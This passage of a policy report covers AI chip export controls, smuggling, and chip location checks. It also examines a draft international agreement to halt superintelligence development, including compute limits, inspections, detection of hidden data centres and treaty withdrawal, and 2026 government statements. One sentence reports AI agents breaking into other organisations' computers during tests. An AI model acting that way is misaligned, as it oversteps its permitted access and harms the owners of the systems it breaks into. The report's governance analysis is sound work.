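At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take just over a year to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for ordinary work, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

The rule also applies to chips that a data centre already owns, if it starts renting them to Chinese customers. Data centres that were doing so before the rule took effect have 90 days to get a licence (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). Chip suppliers must now keep records of how these data centres check who owns their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS also began requiring licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion.

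Nobody has published a reliable count of the rented chips, but renting probably involved more money than smuggling. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in revenue next year (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). Part of the lost revenue would have come from non-Chinese customers in the five newly restricted countries. Nvidia, however, expects no loss because other buyers are waiting.

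Stockpiling is harder to prevent, because rumours of a new rule give buyers a reason to hurry. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion of H20 chips before the licence requirement of April 2025. In the third quarter of 2023, shortly before Dutch restrictions tightened, China's share of ASML's machine sales reached 46%, up from 14% in 2022. ASML said it was mostly filling old orders. Sales figures don't show how much of the buying was precautionary, but China kept the chips and machines it bought before the restrictions took effect.

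### Did a leaky control still work?

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's. The other figures below are approximate because they are derived from these two estimates and the American share of new capacity.

| Capacity at the end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| China: legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.2 |
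| China: smuggled chips | 0.66 (range 0.29 to 1.6) |
| United States | about 15 |
| World | about 22 |

Smuggling increased China's capacity by about half, but China still had far less than the United States. The United States had about 8 times as much capacity as China, compared with over 12 times if there had been no smuggling. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, the ratio was more than 5 to 1. The table doesn't include chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, which would narrow the gap further.

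The United States would have been ahead anyway, because its companies spend far more. Nvidia's sales give some idea of what the controls added. Before October 2023, China and a few other restricted countries brought in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. In the quarter to October 2026, licensed sales to China were about 2% of all revenue. The American boom accounts for part of this fall, and so does Beijing, which was keeping foreign chips out. Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. If so, the Chinese government was holding back nearly as much computing power as smugglers had ever brought in. (At an assumed price of $25,000 each, those chips would have cost $15 billion, which is hard to square with Nvidia's reported sales, so the count may be too high.)

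Chinese developers complain of a chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In November 2025 Tencent said it would invest less that year than planned because it couldn't get enough AI chips. A month later DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than leading American models because the company had used less compute to train it. Tencent's statement is harder to dismiss as blaming a foreign government for weak results, because the company was telling its own shareholders that it would fall short of its plan. Janet Egan of CNAS told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on China's AI progress.

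So the controls worked fairly well at keeping a lead, but they would have failed to cap what China could build. The earlier example of a frontier training run used 16,000 H100s for about two months, and the smuggled chips amount to about 40 times that number. Many owners held them, often in lots of a few hundred, but one well-funded buyer could have gathered enough for such a run. That would matter far more under a ban on large training runs than under pacing.

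### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent years arguing that if American companies left the Chinese market, they would hand it to Chinese competitors. China's government insists that the controls have only strengthened its own AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. These arguments are plainly true in part, because a company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and customers who find the faults in its products. Chinese regulators have also told data centres built with state money to use only domestic chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (2026).

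But the equipment controls limit how many chips factories can make to meet that demand. SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, can't buy ASML's best machines and has to use older ones. Heffernan cites a CNAS estimate that only 26% of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Each Huawei chip is about one-seventh as powerful as Nvidia's B300, so the computing power of Huawei's total output is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030. Huawei's huge data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). Epoch AI's *Why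 China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips where they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented.

China had also been paying to build its own chip industry since at least 2014, well before the AI controls, and it kept H200s out when Washington was willing to sell them. It would probably have pursued independence anyway, though perhaps less urgently. Huang's argument is stronger for the 2030s. If China eventually builds its own advanced machines, the controls will have given the United States a decade or so of advantage but left it unable to use chip supply as leverage. An international agreement that relied on withholding chips would lose that leverage too.

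### Checking where chips are

An export licence specifies where a chip should go, but the exporter often can't tell where it is a year later. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for checking their location. The Commerce Department could choose between data centre inspections, written declarations from companies, and signals from the chips.

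Timing a signal is the hardest of these location checks to fake. A server at a known location exchanges a coded message with the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply comes back after 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 km away. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look nearer. The method is usually precise enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or northern China.

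In March 2026 the US semiconductor industry association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account, but a later decision supports it. At the end of November, the company announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install software that can report the chips' location to US auditors. Georgetown University researchers concluded in September that signals would also be the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

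*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, points out that it gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and refers to "periodic" inspections without saying they must be unannounced. She is right that a data centre with enough notice could prepare for them, as Biopreparat did in 1991. The bill also covers only a chip's location, so nobody could switch off a chip that turned up in China. Foster plans to propose a stricter rule next year that would require an advanced processor to confirm it had a licence before it could run.

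In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict rentals abroad. The Match Act would direct the administration to negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then to impose American controls on those allies' companies. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress still had to pass the defence act, which it has done every year for half a century.

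### A rule its target never accepted

China has no obligation to respect American export law, just as Israel had none to respect the NPT. Beijing acted against illegal CFC-11 because it had promised to stop the gas and had little to lose. It has made no such promise about Nvidia's chips, and it wants the chips that smugglers bring in. Its commerce ministry responded to the November rule by threatening countermeasures.

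Verification is harder for the same reason. American officials can't inspect Chinese data centres and count the chips, so researchers have to rely on indictments, online advertisements and mismatched customs records. If China joined an agreement, it would declare its data centres, and inspectors could compare the declarations with sales records and electricity use. The current controls restrain only China, which is already behind in AI. China would gain less by cheating if the agreement also limited American developers.

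The smuggling figures are therefore a poor forecast of how much evasion an agreed rule would face. Evasion could be lower, because China's police would have a reason to arrest dealers they now leave alone. It could also be higher, because a government that signed and then cheated could use its own agencies and wouldn't need brokers in Malaysia. That government would also start with the chips smugglers have already delivered, and outsiders mostly can't name the owners of those chips.

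## A proposed halt led by the United States and China: could hidden projects be found?

A halt to frontier development would fail quickly if the United States or China stayed out, or if nobody knew where the world's chips were. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the most detailed draft agreement for such a halt, and it tries to deal with both problems. It was written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. The draft has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The halt would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

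### What the draft would ban

The draft bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that ability before a system exists, so the rules limit the compute used in training. A developer could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24, it would have to submit its code and data for review, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Above 10^24, training would be illegal. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10^23 FLOP, because many of them have public weights that anyone can build on.

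The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to train its V3 model in 2024, so training it again would break the agreement. By the draft's count, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could allow exceptions for products such as medical software and self-driving cars.

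Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a declared site. They would still own the chips and could use them over the internet. Within 120 days, each government would submit a register of these chips with their locations and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. Even a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, because the proposal's appendix forecasts registering sites with 10,000 chips on the first day but groups of 16 only in the second year.

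### A council with two vetoes

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Every positive decision would need the consent of both. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Changing a limit this way would be much faster than through a treaty amendment that every government has to ratify.

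The vetoes weaken the draft's challenge inspections, which are modelled on those in the chemical weapons treaty. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so if the United States suspected a site in China, China could block the inspection. Under the chemical weapons treaty, three-quarters of that treaty's council must vote against an inspection to stop it.

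To compensate, each of the two powers would gather its own intelligence and receive everything the technical body learned. A veto would also look suspicious, though it wouldn't prove anything. The obvious fix is to deny the accused government a vote, but the Soviet Union rejected a similar limit on its veto in 1946.

Enforcement would begin with diplomacy, sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. If these failed or there was no time for them, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions. It could sabotage a project through a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The member would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians where practicable and stop once the threat was over. The Council would review the action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, it could not condemn an American or Chinese attack without the attacker's agreement.

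Military threats are least credible against the United States and China, the two countries with the most chips, because both have nuclear weapons. If either caught the other cheating, it would be more likely to resume its own development than to attack. That prospect would deter a government that feared superintelligence and valued the halt, but a government that had stopped believing in the danger would lose little if the halt ended.

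### The authors' own list of costs

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would have major drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would lose money, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspectors might leak secrets, and governments could abuse the power to monitor computers and track researchers. They accept these drawbacks because they consider the AI race more dangerous, and they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt.

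They also admit that neither government seemed worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. An appendix therefore sketches a gradual approach. The two powers would first make a joint declaration on responsible development and begin research on verification. They would then tell each other in confidence where their data centres were and give notice of large training runs. Limits would come only in the third stage.

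Starting gradually would let inspectors test their methods before much depended on them, but it would also give a government time to hide chips. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably didn't exist when they wrote, but that governments could build them as they come to understand how superintelligence would affect their power. If they are right, an accurate early count of the world's chips would be useful even if the later stages never happened.

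### Keeping monitored chips within the rules

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. The eight proposals they compared focused most on monitored chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

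At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are but have to find out what the chips are doing. They can use cameras and measure the site's electricity use. They can also limit how fast the chips exchange data, since with the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one. Or they can require the owner to declare every job, then repeat a sample on equipment they trust and check that the results match.

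Accounting can reveal work that the owner left out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site has 10,000 H100s and that power readings show all of them busy for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days. If the declared jobs explain only 290,000, then 10,000 chip-days are missing. At 40% of full speed, that is

10,000 × 86,400 seconds × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The missing work would be too small for a training run above the 10^24 limit, but it could be enough to illegally extend an existing model. The readings would have to be accurate to about 3% to reveal the missing work.

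*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the American research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

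That is still a plan, because the three technical layers need much research before they could resist a determined government. The human layers could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues also limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for months. For these projects, they suggest devices that both sides have examined and that check a job without revealing the model. If such devices worked, they would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which governments refuse inspection because it reveals too much.

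If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the draft would require the owner to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this last resort when they call the first task solvable. It is technically sound because inspectors can easily confirm that a data centre has no power. But a government would be reluctant to shut down a site that banks and hospitals used every day over an unclear meter reading.

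### Following new chips and finding old ones

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Production depends on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared site, and a factory that didn't allow this would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking could work for some years, since nobody could yet build a secret factory for frontier chips.

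Finding chips already in circulation is harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million are attributed to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

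Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't tell us where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the world's AI chips, though it isn't meant to include small sites. An agreement would close much of this gap, because most owners would presumably obey the law and declare their chips. Inspectors would then have to find the undeclared ones.

Large data centres are easier to find than small ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks much like a hospital's. In one test, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

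Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection is fairly reliable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is actively hiding one, they can't rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They acknowledge that the lower figure rests on a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but they don't publish what they can find.

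### What a hidden site could train

The danger of this gap depends on how fast a hidden site could work. Assume that each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and that the project uses 40% of this. A site with 100,000 chips then performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At that speed it would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. The table also shows the time needed for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest published estimate for any model as of September 2025.

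| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 40 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years |

The last row shows why the draft leaves groups of 16 chips alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that such a group would take two years to reach 10^24, instead of five, because they assume that the chips use less precise calculations, which run faster, and operate at 50% of capacity.

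Nobody could detect and stop a hidden site of 10,000 chips or more before it broke the 10^24 limit. But the limit is set low so that a cheat breaks it long before having anything very dangerous, and models above it already exist without having caused a disaster. It matters more how long other governments would then have to find the site, agree on a response and act. A project with 100,000 chips would match the largest run of 2025 in five months, which leaves them very little time. With 10,000 chips, it would take four years. Unfortunately, Koopmanschap and Barten are least certain about sites between these two sizes.

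A repeat of the largest run of 2025 wouldn't produce superintelligence either. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, or whether current methods could produce it. If it took a hundred times as much compute as that run, the site with 100,000 chips would need 40 years. However, better training methods could reduce the compute needed for a given ability, which would make any fixed compute threshold less effective.

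Among the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one bans training above 10^25 FLOP and two ban it only above 10^27. The hidden site with 100,000 chips would need three days to reach the lower limit and more than nine months to reach the higher one. But the higher limit would let every honest developer train models twice as large as the biggest of 2025, so a cheat could start from a more capable model.

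A government could also break out openly with chips it had declared. If it expelled the inspectors and managed to train one model on a million chips, it would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. Everyone would know, but they would have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, so that a violator would need perhaps a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because it would take away AI services people already use, and because they expect good monitoring and a firm response to be enough. Because that response would have to come so quickly, keeping the chips is probably the draft's biggest gamble.

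### Banning research that fits on eight chips

A limit on compute alone would let developers keep improving their methods, so the draft also restricts research. It would forbid the design of better AI chips and most work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Researchers could still apply AI to subjects such as drug discovery or the climate. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that they see no alternative here. They cite American law, which since 1946 has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it.

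*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by the draft's first author, lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking such a ban, from whistleblower schemes and search warrants to software that reads a company's code and reports forbidden experiments. Research can be hard to detect because it can require very few chips. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the advances behind two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. That is half the number the draft lets anyone own without monitoring. No known method could find every group of chips that small.

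Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in large models, though, so researchers have to test them at a larger scale. If they did this at a declared site, inspectors could compare the training code with a list of approved methods and notice anything new. A secret team might therefore make a discovery on eight chips but still need a large hidden site to exploit it, so enforcing the research ban depends partly on finding hidden data centres.

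### Whether somebody would talk

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. The number of people who can advance frontier AI is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands, so intelligence agencies could keep track of many of them. Governments could encourage informants with anonymous reporting channels, asylum for whole families, and money. The American financial regulator already pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

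Suppose each member of a secret project has a 1% chance of informing in any year, independently of the others. With N members, the chance that at least one informs within a year is

1 − 0.99^N

The paper on DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors. A hidden project of about that size, with 200 members, would have an 87% chance of being exposed within a year. It would have a 57% chance of being exposed within five months, which is how long 100,000 chips would need for a training run as large as the largest of 2025. With 20 members, the chance of exposure within a year falls to 18%.

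Real informants don't decide independently. A government can choose loyal people, isolate them and threaten their relatives, and then the chance that anyone in the group reports the project may be close to zero. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Vladimir Pasechnik defected more than 15 years after its expansion. But people who believe a project might kill their own children have an unusually strong reason to report it.

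Informants may also become scarcer as AI develops. Frontier companies are trying to automate their own research, and Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but few scientists, so there would be fewer people to interview, bribe or persuade. This is a good reason to agree on limits before AI can do the research by itself.

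The remaining methods include interviews, which are cheap, although scientists have never established that lie detectors are reliable. Inspectors could also work full-time inside former AI companies, as American inspectors do in nuclear power stations. A legal ban would drive away investors and most law-abiding researchers. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. He also warns that governments could misuse some of these powers to suppress critics or legitimate science. This risk is low for whistleblower schemes but high for software that monitors everything a researcher types.

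### Countries that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A halt lasting decades therefore has to cover everyone who could build frontier AI.

The draft relies mainly on controlling the supply of chips. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any country outside the agreement. Countries that joined could buy chips and use them under supervision, much as members of the Montreal Protocol could trade in CFCs. According to the draft, the United States and China together could use this control, with sanctions where necessary, to bring in nearly every other country and hold back the rest.

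China's participation would make this embargo much tighter than today's export controls. China is currently both the main target of those controls and the main alternative source of AI chips. If it joined, Huawei couldn't legally supply a country that had refused to sign, so a small country acting alone would have almost nowhere to buy chips.

But the two powers don't control the supply by themselves. They would also need the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, none of which would start with a seat on the Council. Each could reasonably ask for a seat in return, and each new seat would add another veto. Taiwan presents a special difficulty because China claims it as its territory. The draft suggests copying a nuclear arrangement under which Taiwan, which isn't a party to the NPT, admits international inspectors through an agreement with the United States.

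An embargo also leaves a country with the chips it already has. A government that owned 100,000 of them when the agreement began could do everything in the first row of the table without buying any more. The embargo would weaken it only as those chips wore out over several years.

In such cases the draft would allow force as a last resort, but the legal basis for this is doubtful. Members would promise not to treat a Protective Action as aggression, but that promise would not bind a country that never signed. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. The Charter grants that right when an armed attack occurs, and many lawyers would not extend it to a data centre that might one day become dangerous. Attacking a country with nuclear weapons, such as India, might be too risky even if it were legal.

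The paper cites the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. It shows that governments are willing to attack a programme they fear, but inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium afterwards. Attackers who raided a data centre might likewise not know which chips or copies of a model had survived.

### How a halt would end

The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, but suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once researchers had a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence, and there would have to be strong controls on misuse and perhaps a single development project under global supervision.

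Such conditions have little precedent in treaties. Finke examined eight agreements, including the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1922 Washington treaty on warships. None specifies conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate how long the agreement lasts and how a dissatisfied member may leave.

Finke proposes a fixed term of five years instead, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely resuming development. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. Finke argues that nobody can define "safe enough" today and that the experience of a halt would help. Governments may also accept a five-year halt when they would refuse a permanent one.

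The drawback is that the halt would be due to end on a set date, however dangerous AI still was. Developers who expected it to expire could spend the last year preparing to race, and companies would know when to lobby against renewal. New START expired on schedule without a successor, even though both sides had said they wanted limits of some kind.

Other conditions also have problems. Governments could wait until several years have passed without a serious AI accident, but good behaviour by weaker models would be poor evidence about stronger ones. They could ask a council of experts, but might reject its answer.

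The most important difference between the two plans is what happens if governments disagree. Under the draft, the halt continues until the United States and China both agree to relax it, so either could prolong it indefinitely. Under Finke's plan, it ends unless the members renew it. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would probably be fatal should prefer the draft's rule, but a government that fears being trapped by its rival is more likely to sign Finke's.

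The plans also differ on withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement suddenly obtained enough chips to catch up, members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would give members no right to withdraw.

Scher and colleagues worry more about a member leaving. Their agreement would require twelve months' notice, during which the country must hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. It would still be subject to Protective Actions after it left. But a government that left in order to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to give up its chips first, and it might not wait twelve months either. They recognize that sanctions didn't stop North Korea after it withdrew from the NPT.

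They therefore mention stronger safeguards, which the draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences. Members could also keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. With any of these safeguards, a country that left would lose much of its computing power at once. But each government would have to give its main rival, or a third country, the power to switch off its AI, and engineers haven't yet built locks that a determined state couldn't break.

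## What governments accepted and refused in 2026

Neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed ready for a halt in 2025. In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and people inside the industry asked for restraint.

AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July. Dario Amodei of Anthropic followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that developers coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised to do the same. The rest of the plan needs governments, because competitors who agree to hold back products may break competition law, and no American company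 can bind a Chinese one.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement by national leaders. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre said they were responding to concerns from AI companies.

The official text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

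- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and outside evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

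The leaders demanded mandatory testing from companies, but only governments can make testing mandatory, and the leaders didn't promise to pass any law. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, which has a legal right to inspect, but the leaders asked only for a discussion of whether to create something similar. The Call isn't binding and specifies no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

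Twenty-two people signed the Call at its launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. (Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may be why some reports counted more countries.) The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Russia isn't on the official list either, so none of the five governments that hold a veto in the UN Security Council signed at the launch.

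The absences of the United States and China matter most because nearly all frontier developers are there. Britain was also absent, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement himself, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). France, which was absent too, produced its own declaration in November.

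Some critics thought the signatories should have acted at home first. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. He has a point about the European signatories, because the Commission can already punish developers under the AI Act. National enforcement would achieve much less for Kenya or Kazakhstan, which have little power over a developer in California.

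### The Security Council hears three executives

The UN General Assembly opened the same week. António Guterres, the outgoing secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, pressed for stronger controls. Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a summary of the week by the head of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, also describes the Security Council meeting of 23 September. At that meeting, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

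The Security Council could, in principle, oblige all UN members to make their AI developers report serious incidents, using a binding resolution like the one it passed in 2004 against nuclear trafficking by private actors. But the United States could veto such a resolution, and Trump had ruled out international control of AI the day before.

The executives' requests were also among the milder proposals that week. Aguirre wanted every country to license developers, keep those that fail basic safety requirements out of its market, and halt work on the most dangerous abilities, particularly recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

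### The White House accord

Six days later, on 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported, but it has no legal force.

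An external auditor resembles the independent evaluator in the Call for Control, so the disagreement is partly about who would be in charge. Under the accord, a company that ignored its auditor would lose some reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill. That loss, L in the deterrence formula, would be small compared with the value of releasing a leading model first. The accord also covers no Chinese developers.

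### The Paris Call

On 9 November, Macron held an online meeting of governments and companies that produced a declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The signatories agreed on the need for predictable regulation, rigorous evaluation, and quick results in incident reporting and verification. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.

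The developers also promised to disclose known risks and build in ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Evaluations are to cover loss of control as well as misuse, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

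The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026)). The first signatories did not include Google, Meta, Musk's company or any Chinese developer. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but did not sign at first either. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

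The companies' promise to include ways to interrupt models is more specific than anything in the Call for Control, and the companies could carry it out. If the public directory appears, outsiders will at least be able to see which developers have submitted results.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had held no such talks since May 2024. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would lead the American side. Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington. The Americans proposed that each country notify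 the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

Both governments published their own accounts of what the presidents then agreed. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's statement also included a dialogue and a channel. China added that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI must stay under human control, according to War on the Rocks (2026), an American website on defence.

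Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report through the U.S.-China channel or what each side would have to disclose. The EU has the same difficulty even with a written law, as the argument over OpenAI's unreported RubyGems incident showed. A government can also warn its rival only about incidents it knows about, and developers have sometimes been slow to notice what their agents were doing.

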